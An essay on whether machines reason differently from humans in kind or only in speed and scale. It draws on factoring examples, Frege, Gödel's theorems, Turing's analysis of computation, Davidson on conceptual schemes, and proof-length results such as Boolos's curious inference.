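# Do machines reason differently from humans in kind, or only in speed and scale?

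## The question and what would count as an answer

Computer programs now prove theorems, propose new materials and beat the best human players at chess and Go. Philosophers and computer scientists have disputed whether machines reason as people do since long before these programs existed. One side holds that machines far more capable than people would reason in ways people could never follow. The other holds that all valid inference follows the same logic, and that a machine only applies it faster and to more material.

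Most of the programs in question are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. A network's behaviour depends on millions or even trillions of numerical weights, whereas an older kind of program followed rules that a person wrote. Engineers train a network by running it on many examples while a procedure shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error.

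The astrophysicist Martin Rees argued for a difference in kind by noting that a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory, and that there may likewise be aspects of reality that human brains cannot take in. More time would not help the chimpanzee. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) applies this idea to machines much more intelligent than people. He argues that some of their decisions will have no explanation that is both fully accurate and understandable to humans. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the system it explains, and some things cannot be shortened without losing information.

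The physicist David Deutsch makes the opposite case. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why machines should be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch replied that brains have universality, meaning that they can carry out any computation another computer can, given enough time and memory. On this view, a better machine differs from a brain only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. Even if some other mind had a special organ for a concept that humans lack, Deutsch argues, that organ would itself be a computer, so people could build one and attach it. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* reproduced in the forum thread *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, he answers Rees that people can use computers to understand what they cannot understand unaided, as they have done for centuries with pencil and paper. If he is right, machines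 may reach what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, but never quality superintelligence, which is much more intelligent in kind.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states both positions more exactly. A machine may use concepts that people do not already have. People could learn some of these, with effort or a good explanation. The paper calls those that no translation could convey to people "alien concepts". Its "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that humans can understand everything important in such a machine's behaviour (in the weaker version, most of it), given time, memory aids and good explanations. The paper does not argue that the conjecture is true and leaves it to others to prove or refute.

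### Four questions under one phrase

Part of the trouble is that "different in kind" covers four separate questions:

1. Does the machine use other rules of valid inference?
2. Could a person check its steps?
3. Could a person understand the result?
4. Could a person have found it?

Checking a result means confirming that it is correct, step by step or by experiment, which doesn't require knowing why it holds. A simple arithmetic example shows how much the answers can differ.

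Which two whole numbers, both greater than 1, give 8,633 when multiplied together? The plain way to find out is to try divisors. If 8,633 has two such factors, one of them must lie below its square root, which is about 92.9, so it is enough to try the prime numbers up to that point: 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. There are 24 of them. The first 23 all leave a remainder. The last one, 89, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes one multiplication:

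89 × 97 = 8,900 − 267 = 8,633.

Someone who has done that multiplication has checked the result completely and still has no idea how to factor the next number. But 8,633 also lies just 16 below 8,649, which is 93², and 16 is itself a square. Hence

8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4)(93 + 4) = 89 × 97.

The same trick works on any number that is the difference of two squares, because x² − y² equals (x − y)(x + y). The University of Maryland's lecture slides *Quadratic Sieve* introduce the rule with a similar number, 8,051 = 90² − 7² = 83 × 97. The mathematician Carl Pomerance was asked to factor 8,051 in a school contest, and Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020) reprints his account. He felt sure there was a clever way, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, turned to trial division too late and missed the problem.

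A machine could run the 24 divisions and print only "89 × 97". It would be following the rules of ordinary arithmetic, and anyone could check its answer. But the printout would contain nothing about the two squares, so a person who wanted to understand why these factors turn up would have to work that out alone. Whether a person can find the answer depends on how much time they have. Pomerance, for example, failed in a contest on a problem that 23 divisions would have settled.

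Larger numbers widen the gap between finding factors and checking them. In the 1870s the economist William Stanley Jevons asked which two numbers multiply to 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know, as other slides from the University of Maryland recount. The answer is 89,681 × 96,079. Trial division has to test more than 8,000 primes before it reaches the smaller factor. Programming Praxis (2017) credits Fermat with a systematic version of the trick with squares. It takes the first whole number above the target's square root, squares it, subtracts the target, and checks whether the result is a square. If not, it tries the next whole number. On Jevons's number this succeeds at the 56th attempt, with 92,880² − 3,199². A patient clerk who knew the method could have done this by hand. Jevons mistook the lack of a method for a permanent barrier, and anyone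 who declares a machine's result out of human reach could be making the same mistake.

### Deduction, induction and search

The question about rules of inference concerns logic in the strict sense. An inference is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives an example: if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol; it charges high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. The argument is valid even if the first premise is false, because validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A proof is a chain of valid steps, each of which applies a small rule, such as inferring A from "A and B". A person or a fairly simple program can therefore check a proof without considering what it means.

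Philosophers have long contrasted this stepwise reasoning with seeing a connection at once. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) traces the contrast from Aristotle through Locke, who described reasoning as discovery by way of intermediate ideas. Perhaps a larger mind would see at a glance what a person reaches in forty steps, which would be an enormous advantage even without any new rules of reasoning.

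Besides deduction, which derives what must follow, machines also use induction, which generalises from cases and can therefore be wrong. Someone who has seen only white swans may conclude that the next one will be white, and then see a black one. The factoring example carries the same risk. Fermat's method factors both 8,051 and 8,633 with the first square tried, so a person might expect it to work as quickly on nearby numbers. But 8,637 is 3 × 2,879, and Fermat's method is slow when the factors are far apart. It needs 1,349 attempts here, while trial division needs two.

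Search means trying candidates against a test, as in trial division. It requires no insight, only enough time and a test that can tell success from failure. Machines have an obvious advantage at this, which can make them seem strange. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who observed in August 2026 that the machines' successes in mathematics had mostly been counterexamples. They came from wide knowledge and from exploring many paths that people would have judged unlikely to lead anywhere. The difference is in which paths the machine explores, since a proof or counterexample from an unpromising path still has to satisfy the usual rules.

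Induction leaves more room for a real difference. Logicians have several rival accounts of what makes an inductive argument good, and no agreed rules by which to judge a machine. A neural network trained on thousands of known compounds may pick up regularities that no chemist has noticed or named. The discovery of new materials depends mostly on this and on search. A network estimates which unknown compounds would be stable, a program sifts candidates by those estimates, and a laboratory tries to make those that pass. The validity of each step matters little there, since a good prediction can rest on a guess and the experiment decides. So even if all valid inference is one logic, that covers only part of what machines do, and defenders of the view need a further argument for the rest. Deutsch tries to supply one by appealing to universality.

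### In principle and in practice

The words "could a person" are also ambiguous. A difference in principle means that a person could not follow the reasoning even with unlimited time, paper and patience. A difference in practice means that a person could follow it with enough time and memory, but no real person has enough of them. Deutsch concedes a good deal about differences in practice. There are versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, that nobody could solve within the age of the universe, and no machine could solve some of those either.

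Writers on the other side often describe practical limits in language that suggests limits in principle. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page text that it presented as a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, together with 616,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check each step of a proof. When Gamburd wrote soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the full text, though he thinks people presumably still could. He fears the next stage, proofs too alien and labyrinthine for any mind to fathom "in a single human life". But a proof that would take three lifetimes to understand is beyond people only in practice, and a later author may shorten it.

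Unlimited time only partly settles the matter in favour of "the same logic". It goes a long way towards settling whether a person could check the steps, but much less towards settling whether they would understand them. In one reply in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, the writer imagines working out by hand a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, with an endless notebook and endless time. The writer could probably do it but would not understand the result. In another reply, the objection to Deutsch is that if a person needs the paper at every step, the understanding lies in the person and the paper together, and the person alone may have none. Deutsch can answer that people who use notes usually end up remembering the main points. That is true of the proofs people write now, but the dispute is over whether it would hold for every possible proof.

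Neural networks already show the same split. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics and code specify a network completely, so in principle nothing about it is hidden. A person could carry out its multiplications one by one. In practice, networks have so many weights and nested functions that most attempts to analyze them fail. Yampolskiy adds that one could rewrite any network as a gigantic tree of "if" statements, which people could read and still not understand.

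### How to tell that someone has understood

Understanding is harder to test than correctness, and the philosopher Carl Hempel thought it a subjective by-product of science, of no interest to philosophy. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, look for outward evidence of it. They borrow a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. If a machine discovered the best battery material in history, this would not count as understanding if chemists could not use the underlying principles elsewhere without a computer. Krenn and colleagues also treat the ability to pass an insight on to a human expert as sufficient evidence of having it. They devised these conditions to judge machines,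 but the conditions work just as well for judging whether people understand a result they received from a machine.

Together with the requirement that an explanation be simpler than what it explains, this gives three signs that a person has understood a result: they can restate it more briefly, predict new cases correctly without the machine, and teach it to others. In the factoring example, "93² − 4²" replaces a list of 24 divisions. Anyone who understands the method can work out without a calculator that 9,991, which is 100² − 3², must be 97 × 103. They can also teach a classmate to factor 8,051 in a few minutes. No single sign is conclusive, since a slogan is also short and pupils can learn a recipe by heart, so a judgment that someone has understood should rest on all three.

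These signs set a lower standard than Yampolskiy does, and much of the disagreement is about how strict the standard should be. He imagines a bank's system that weighs a hundred facts about each loan applicant. An explanation that names the two most important facts leaves out ninety-eight, and the decision might have been different based on those two alone. The explanation fails his standard of complete accuracy. It might pass the standard of Krenn and colleagues if a loan officer who had learned it could predict most decisions on new applicants. Human science has always used the looser standard. Yampolskiy's argument from compression also has a gap. The mathematics proves that some strings of digits have no shorter form, but it does not show that the decisions people most want explained are among them.

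"A person" can also mean a community. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) describe understanding as a shared ability to explain, predict and contest claims. This ability is spread across many people and passed on to new ones, so no single member needs to have all of it. Where it is missing, they propose that science record a finding as verified but not yet understood. Medicine has long had such findings. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one.

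## 1879–1974: Could there be a logic that humans cannot follow?

Aristotle and George Boole had each written down parts of logic. In his 1879 booklet *Begriffsschrift* ("concept writing"), the German mathematician Gottlob Frege wrote down enough of it for mathematics. The booklet's first chapter appears in English in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1952). Frege wanted a notation in which a proof shows everything its validity depends on.

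Frege needed only one rule for combining two judgments, which was to infer A from "if B, then A" together with B. He justified it by counting cases. A and B can each be true or false, which makes four combinations. "If B, then A" excludes only the one in which B is true and A is false. Adding B excludes the two in which B is false. In the one remaining combination, A is true. Frege remarked that he chose a single rule for convenience and that this choice implied nothing about psychology.

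### Beings whose logic contradicts ours

That remark touched on a quarrel over whether logic is part of psychology, which German-speaking philosophers fought most intensely between 1890 and 1914, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If it is, the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to work, and other minds might work by other laws. Frege attacked this view in the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He asked what we should conclude if we met beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours and often led them to opposite results in practice. He argued that a logician who treats logic as psychology could only report that their laws hold for them and ours for us. Frege himself would say we had found "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

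He called it madness because he distinguished what is true from what someone takes to be true. "Every object is identical with itself" is a law of logic, and it doesn't mention people or dates. "People in 1893 cannot regard an object as different from itself" describes how people think, and such a claim could be true of us and false of the strangers without contradiction. If two groups disagree about the law itself, one can ask who is right, and a logician who allows that question has accepted a standard that doesn't depend on how anyone thinks.

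A stubborn opponent could refuse the question and only list which sentences each group accepts. James Conant examines this reply in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (1991) and finds in Frege a deeper argument against it. If the strangers' judgments conflict with ours, the conflict is a logical one, and describing it already requires the principle that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. If their judgments don't conflict with ours, the strangers are just making different noises, and they disagree with us no more than two cows that moo differently disagree with each other. Either way, the opponent has not described a rival way of reasoning.

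Descartes had left room for a logic that humans cannot follow. He held that God could have made contradictories true together, and that people can know this without being able to comprehend it, much as they can touch a mountain without getting their arms around it. Anyone who believes in machine reasoning that people could never follow needs a similar distinction between knowing and comprehending, because the belief is itself a human thought about something supposedly outside human thought.

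Conant presses a difficulty for Frege's side also. If "illogical thought" describes nothing, it is hard to see what the sentence "there cannot be illogical thought" rules out. So the thought experiment sets a condition for calling what a creature does reasoning, but doesn't establish which creatures could exist. The condition is that we share enough logic with the creature to tell its assertions from its denials. A program that submits proofs to a human-written checker meets that condition from the start.

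### What Gödel proved in 1929

Frege's argument leaves open whether some valid inferences need rules beyond his, perhaps ones that no person has thought of. Platonic Realms' *Gödel's Theorems* recounts that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked a precise version of this question in 1928. Kurt Gödel answered it in his doctoral dissertation the next year and published the result in 1930.

The result concerns first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" range over objects such as numbers or people, but not over the properties of those objects. A structure is any collection of objects together with a decision about which of them each predicate applies to. Gödel's completeness theorem is then:

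If a first-order sentence is true in every structure where all the premises are true, it can be derived from those premises in a finite number of steps using a fixed set of simple rules.

The converse, soundness, also holds, so the rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A short derivation goes from the premise that every horse is an animal to the conclusion that every head of a horse is the head of an animal. Aristotle's syllogisms cannot handle this inference because it involves a relation between two things.

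1. Every horse is an animal. (Premise.)
2. Suppose that h is the head of some horse.
3. Call that horse b. Then b is a horse, and h is the head of b. (From 2.)
4. b is a horse. (First half of 3.)
5. If b is a horse, then b is an animal. (Line 1, applied to b.)
6. b is an animal. (Frege's rule, from 4 and 5.)
7. h is the head of b. (Second half of 3.)
8. b is an animal, and h is the head of b. (From 6 and 7.)
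9. h is the head of some animal. (From 8.)
10. If h is the head of some horse, then h is the head of some animal. (Supposing 2 led to 9.)
11. Every head of a horse is the head of an animal. (From 10, since h could have been anything.)

Most people see the conclusion at once and would find the eleven lines tedious. A larger mind might see the conclusion of a thousand-line derivation just as quickly, and anyone who doubted it could still check each line.

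Suppose a machine infers a conclusion from some premises in one leap, by a process nobody understands. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if the inference is valid in first-order logic, the conclusion can also be derived by the familiar rules, however the machine reached it. If no derivation exists, some structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so the leap was a mistake. No valid first-order inference therefore requires a higher kind of logic to justify it. This applies to nearly all of present mathematics, which can be stated as first-order consequences of the axioms of set theory.

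It also covers reasoning with concepts that people lack. If F, G and R replace "horse", "animal" and "head of", every line above still follows from the earlier ones. A clerk could check the derivation without knowing what F means, even if no human language had a word for it.

### A clerk with squared paper

Completeness concerns what follows from what, whereas Alan Turing asked what anyone can do by following rules. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) analysed what a "computer", which then meant a person who calculated, does with pencil and paper.

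Turing argued that the paper a person calculates on might as well be a single strip of squares, like one row from a child's arithmetic book. The person uses a finite number of symbols, because with infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart. The person can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number without comparing them digit by digit. Turing assumed that the person's relevant states of mind are finite in number too. The work then breaks down into steps so small that it's hard to imagine dividing them further. In each step, the person may change one symbol or shift attention by a limited distance, and may pass into another state of mind. The present state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step.

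A machine can do all of this. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, leaving a blank square after each. It prints 0 and steps right, steps right again, prints 1 and steps right, steps right again, and returns to its first state. He then turned the table of instructions into a number by giving each sign a digit:

31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

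A machine's instructions fit on a strip of squares, so another machine can read them and carry them out. Turing gave the full table for a single machine, the universal machine, that does this for every other. David Deutsch later used this property, universality, in his argument about minds.

Turing argued that a machine can calculate whatever a clerk can calculate by rule. The converse matters more to the dispute over machine reasoning, and it is easier to see. Each step of a Turing machine involves only reading a symbol, looking up a line in a table and following the instruction there. A patient person with enough paper could therefore carry out any computation that a digital machine performs, including those of a neural network.

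Turing also described a way to do without the clerk's "state of mind." The clerk stops after every step, forgets the work, and leaves a note explaining how to continue. A different clerk could then do each step, so a thousand clerks could correctly finish a machine's calculation without any of them knowing what it was for.

Turing admitted that arguments about what people can compute are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". In 1972 Gödel objected to one of them on the grounds that a mind is not static. Its distinguishable states may be finite in number at any moment, he argued, but nothing shows that the number stays below a fixed limit as the mind develops. His objection concerns whether machines can do everything people can, and gives no reason to think that machines could do something that a person with paper could not.

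### Truths that the rules do not reach

Turing described a machine that goes through all possible first-order proofs in order. Because first-order logic is complete, the machine eventually finds a proof of every valid formula. If a formula is not valid, the machine may run forever without establishing that, and Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid. He did this by constructing, for each computing machine, a formula that is provable if and only if that machine ever prints a 0. He had already shown that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0.

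Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 set another limit. They apply to any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. The first theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, is that every such system has a sentence of arithmetic that it neither proves nor refutes. Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is true exactly if the system does not prove G. If the system did prove G, it would also prove that such a proof exists, and so contradict itself. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which makes G true. The second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

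Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems are compatible because the first is about the rules of inference and the second is about the axioms. G is true of the ordinary whole numbers, but the axioms also fit other, stranger structures, and G is false in some of those. So the axioms are too weak to imply G, even though the rules of inference can derive everything that does follow from them.

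Full second-order logic has no complete proof system, meaning that no checkable set of rules captures all its valid inferences. This logic allows statements about all properties or sets of objects, as well as about the objects themselves. Frege's system of 1879 was already second-order, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic, Theorem, and Foundations for Arithmetic* notes. A few second-order axioms can describe the ordinary whole numbers and no other structure, so every truth of arithmetic follows from them. If such a set of rules existed, a machine could use it to list every truth of arithmetic, which would contradict the first incompleteness theorem.

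So there are valid inferences that no fixed set of rules can derive. But a computer always runs some program, so a program can list the theorems it proves, and Gödel's limit applies to it just as it does to anyone who works from written axioms. A very capable machine might adopt new axioms, for instance about extremely large infinite sets, and prove things that people cannot prove from theirs. People could check each derivation and still have no way to tell whether the new axioms are true. That would be a serious difference, but it would lie in the premises rather than the logic.

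### The argument that people exceed machines

Some philosophers have drawn the opposite lesson from Gödel, that people can reason in a way machines cannot. J. R. Lucas argued for this in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose a machine could prove everything a human mathematician can. The machine corresponds to some formal system, and there is a sentence G that the system cannot prove. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. They conclude that no machine can do everything the mathematician can.

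The premise sounds plausible, since the surprising part of Gödel's result, according to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, is that we can recognise some statements as true although our axioms do not yield them. The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, before Lucas published, is that this recognition depends on knowing that the system is consistent. The mathematician can prove only "if the system is consistent, then G", which the system can prove too. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) explains that proving this conditional inside the system is the main step in Gödel's second theorem. To get further than the machine, the mathematician would have to know that the machine's system is consistent. Nobody has shown how a person could know this about a system complex enough to reproduce a human mathematician.

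Frege's own career suggests that a feeling of certainty is not enough. In the *Basic Laws* he added an axiom about collections that he took to be a law of logic. He was a very careful logician, yet he had worked for years in an inconsistent system when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that the axiom led to a contradiction. Russell found the contradiction by considering the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves.

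Lucas answered that people cannot be inconsistent machines, because every statement follows from a contradiction, and people do not assert every statement. But people who discover a contradiction usually stop and look for the error, and an engineer could build a machine that did the same. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are problems in arithmetic that the mind can never solve. He thought the first more likely but did not claim to have proved it.

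### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

In 1974 the American philosopher Donald Davidson extended Frege's line of thought from logic to concepts. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* argues that the idea of a "conceptual scheme" totally different from ours makes no sense, although people often speak of cultures, or possible minds, with schemes so different that neither side could understand the other.

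On Davidson's account, to have a conceptual scheme is to have a language, and two schemes differ to the extent that no one can translate one language into the other. If a creature's language were wholly untranslatable, we would need some reason to think its noises were a language at all. Usually, the reason is that we can work out what the speaker believes and means. To do that, we have to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and coherent by our standards, since otherwise any sound could mean anything. For example, when a stranger makes the same sound whenever rain starts, we take it to mean "rain" because we assume that the stranger has noticed the rain. Without such shared beliefs, we have no evidence that the creature speaks or thinks. Translation can partly fail, but we can identify those failures only against a background of successful translation.

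Davidson considered a way around this, in which we could translate Saturnian and the Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. He replied that we would have no way to recognise that what the Saturnians were doing with Plutonian was translation.

Thomas Nagel made a serious objection to Davidson's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines a world where nobody develops beyond the mental age of nine. These people have a language and know many things, but they could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorems, which would still be true. If one of their philosophers argued that talk of truths beyond their reach was meaningless, the argument would be wrong. Nagel sees no reason to assume that we are in a better position. Davidson's argument concerns what we could recognise, but things may exist that we cannot recognise.

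The objection seems to mean that Davidson established less than he claimed. It does not fully support Nagel either, because the nine-year-olds share a language and a logic with the physicists who surpass them. The children lack concepts and capacity, but they do not follow alien rules of inference. Machines also offer a kind of evidence that Davidson did not discuss. If a device kept printing the factors of enormous numbers, people could check its answers by multiplication and would have good reason to think it used some effective method, even if nobody could interpret any of its internal states. Davidson could fairly respond that people had understood its answers, so translation had failed only in part.

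### Other logics that people have learned

Logicians have devised many logics since Frege, who wrote as though there were only one. The best-studied rival to his grew out of a dispute about proof. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer held that a mathematical statement is true only if someone can construct a proof of it. He therefore rejected the general law that every statement is either true or false. His student Arend Heyting published rules for the resulting "intuitionistic" logic in 1930.

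A small theorem shows what is at stake. Are there two irrational numbers a and b such that a to the power b is rational? Consider √2 to the power √2. If it is rational, it is itself the example. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 once more:

(√2^√2)^√2 = √2² = 2,

which is rational, so this gives an example instead. A classical mathematician is satisfied. An intuitionist points out that the proof never establishes which of the two pairs works, and asks for a definite one. The pair √2 and log₂ 9 will do, since both are irrational and √2 to the power log₂ 9 is exactly 3.

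Students learn both classical and intuitionistic reasoning, and mathematicians move between them. In 1933 Gödel published a translation that turns every theorem of classical arithmetic into a theorem of intuitionistic arithmetic. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gödel completeness theorem*, his completeness theorem also carries over to intuitionistic and modal logic (the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly") if the notion of a structure is suitably widened. Logics that tolerate some contradictions are about as close as anyone has come to what Descartes thought only God could bring about, and philosophy departments teach those too.

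The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that these logics are real rivals. He argued that someone who rejects "A or not A" has only changed what "or" and "not" mean. Whether or not he was right, people can follow reasoning in these logics. People invented all of them, which may explain why people can learn them. But if a machine applies the rules of an unfamiliar logic step by step, Turing's clerk can apply them too.

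### What a checkable step leaves open

But the clerk's very modest abilities do not include seeing why anyone would want a word for F. A concept can make a subject understandable, but the rules of inference neither supply concepts nor explain them. Nagel's nine-year-olds could perhaps learn to check a derivation in general relativity symbol by symbol, but they would understand no more physics than before.

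The rules also do not determine which derivation to look for. Turing's machine that lists all proofs would eventually reach every theorem of first-order logic, including endless trivial ones, but it would not single out the interesting ones. Turing also defined a sequence of digits that no machine can compute in full, and remarked that after a certain point "an essentially new method" would be necessary to obtain more of them. His paper does not explain where new methods come from, or whether people and machines would find the same ones.

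Completeness also guarantees only that a derivation is finite. The proof about horses takes eleven lines, but another proof could satisfy Gödel's theorem and have more lines than anyone could read in a lifetime.

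## 1936–1992: When a proof is too long for anyone to follow

The length of a theorem's shortest proof depends on the system used to prove it. Gödel published a two-page note about this in 1936, comparing systems of arithmetic of different orders. First-order arithmetic is about whole numbers only, second-order arithmetic adds sets of whole numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. His incompleteness theorems had already implied that moving up an order makes new theorems provable. The note claimed that the move also shortens infinitely many of the old proofs, by more than any computable bound. For example, some theorems with an n-step proof in the higher system can also be proved in the lower one, but only in more than 2ⁿ steps. The same is true if 2ⁿ is replaced by any other function of n that a computer could evaluate.

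Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, recounts that Gödel never supplied a proof. Andrzej Mostowski proved a version in 1952 that measures length in symbols. Gödel had measured it in steps, and Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of that version.

A relative of Gödel's sentence G shows how such a gap can arise. Let H be a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly if first-order arithmetic has no proof of H shorter than a googolplex of symbols (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If such a proof existed, H would be false, and first-order arithmetic could refute H by exhibiting the proof. A consistent system cannot both prove and refute H, so no such proof exists and H is true. First-order arithmetic can prove H by listing every string shorter than a googolplex and checking that none is a proof of H, but this takes more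 than a googolplex of symbols. Second-order arithmetic can prove that first-order arithmetic is consistent, and then prove H by the argument above, without the list. Replacing the googolplex with a far larger computable number barely lengthens H, so there is no computable bound on how much longer first-order proofs can be than second-order ones.

Sometimes a richer system shortens proofs without adding any theorems about numbers. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) gives the example of ACA₀, which extends first-order arithmetic with certain sets of numbers. People working only in first-order arithmetic could in principle prove every statement about whole numbers that is provable in ACA₀, but their proofs might be vastly longer.

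### What a lemma saves

Mathematicians mostly shorten proofs with lemmas, which are intermediate results that they prove once and then reuse. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen gave the name "cut" to the rule that permits this, and in 1935 he showed how to remove every cut from a first-order proof. The resulting proof contains only parts of the premises and the conclusion, though the objects they refer to may differ. This appeals to people who build automatic provers, because a program that works without cuts never has to guess a lemma.

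Removing a lemma means copying its proof into every place where the lemma was used. If each of ten lemmas uses the one before it twice, and the theorem uses the tenth twice, removing all ten leaves 1,024 copies of the first lemma's proof. This growth is exponential, and general lemmas can make it far worse.

Suppose that 0 is red, and that the number after a red number is always red. Call x blue if adding 2ˣ to any red number gives a red number. Then 0 is blue, because 2⁰ is 1. If x is blue, so is x + 1, because adding 2ˣ⁺¹ is the same as adding 2ˣ twice. And if x is blue, then 2ˣ is red, because it is 0 + 2ˣ. Four steps from 0 show that 4 is blue, so 16 is red. Now call x green if adding 2ˣ to any blue number gives a blue number. By the same argument, four steps show that 4 is green, so 16 is blue and 65,536 is red. Defining one more colour in the same way shows that 2 to the power 65,536,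 a number with 19,729 digits, is red. Each definition takes a few lines and adds another exponent. Without these definitions, the proof would have to go up from 0 one number at a time.

Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov proved in 1979 that no bound smaller than such towers of exponents limits how much a proof can grow when its lemmas are removed. Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, constructed a series of formulas whose proofs with lemmas grow only in proportion to the formula's place in the series. Without lemmas, no tower of fixed height bounds their growth. The sixth formula has a 253-line proof with lemmas, but a proof in resolution, a method common in automatic provers, takes at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses. Orevkov (1984), in *Upper bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, showed that the growth is also no worse than a tower,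 since a proof of height h with l different lines has a lemma-free version whose height is less than a tower of l twos with h on top.

Ordinary mathematics rarely comes near these extremes, but lemmas can still shorten its proofs enormously. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured proofs in mathlib, a large library that people have written in Lean. About 74% of the lemmas inside those proofs are used only once, so they organise the argument without shortening it. Yet some proofs contain hundreds of nested lemmas and would be 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times as long without them, both more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

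### Boolos's curious inference

The American philosopher George Boolos published the best-known example in 1987, under the title "A Curious Inference". It has five premises:

1. For every n, f(n, 1) = s1.
2. For every x, f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x).
3. For every n and x, f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)).
4. D(1).
5. For every x, if D(x), then D(sx).

The conclusion is D(f(ssss1, ssss1)). If s means "the number after", then ssss1 is 5, and D can be any property that 1 has and that n + 1 has whenever n has it. The formula then means that f(5, 5) has this property.

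The first three premises determine f. By premise 2, each step along the first row adds 2, so f(1, x) = 2x. By premise 3, if the entry to the left of an entry in a later row is k, that entry equals the kth entry in the row above. The second row therefore doubles at each step, so f(2, x) = 2ˣ. In the third row, f(3, 4) is f(2, 16), or 2¹⁶.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
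| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. The last entry in the table is a tower of 65,536 twos. f(5, 3) already equals that entry, and the conclusion concerns f(5, 5).

The inference is valid in first-order logic, so by Gödel's completeness theorem a first-order derivation exists. The obvious one starts from D(1) and applies premise 5 until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos proved that any derivation in a standard first-order system would be impractically long. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, reports Boolos's lower bound as f(4, 4) symbols. Boolos concluded that no "actual or conceivable creature or device" could write down such a derivation.

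*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that first-order lemmas like the colours above would not shorten the derivation enough, because the lemma that would help is about all properties, and first-order logic cannot express it. Orevkov's upper bound gives a rough idea of why first-order lemmas are not enough. They can shorten a proof by at most a tower whose height depends on the number of lines in the version with lemmas. Since f(5, 5) is a tower with far more than f(4, 4) storeys, that version would still need an impossible number of lines.

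In second-order logic a proof takes a page or two. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains sx whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is inductive, and it lies inside every other inductive set. Premises 4 and 5 make the things with property D an inductive set, so everything in N has property D. The number 5 is in N, since it comes from 1 by four applications of s. It remains to show that f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are.

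Say that row n is safe if f(n, x) is in N for every x in N.

- Row 1 is safe. It begins with s1, which is in N, and each later entry comes from the one before by applying s twice.
- If row n is safe, so is the next row. That row also begins with s1. Each later entry is f(n, z), where z is the entry before it. If z is in N, then f(n, z) is in N too, because row n is safe.

So the set of n with safe rows is inductive, and every row numbered by a member of N is safe. Row 5 is therefore safe, so f(5, 5) is in N and has property D.

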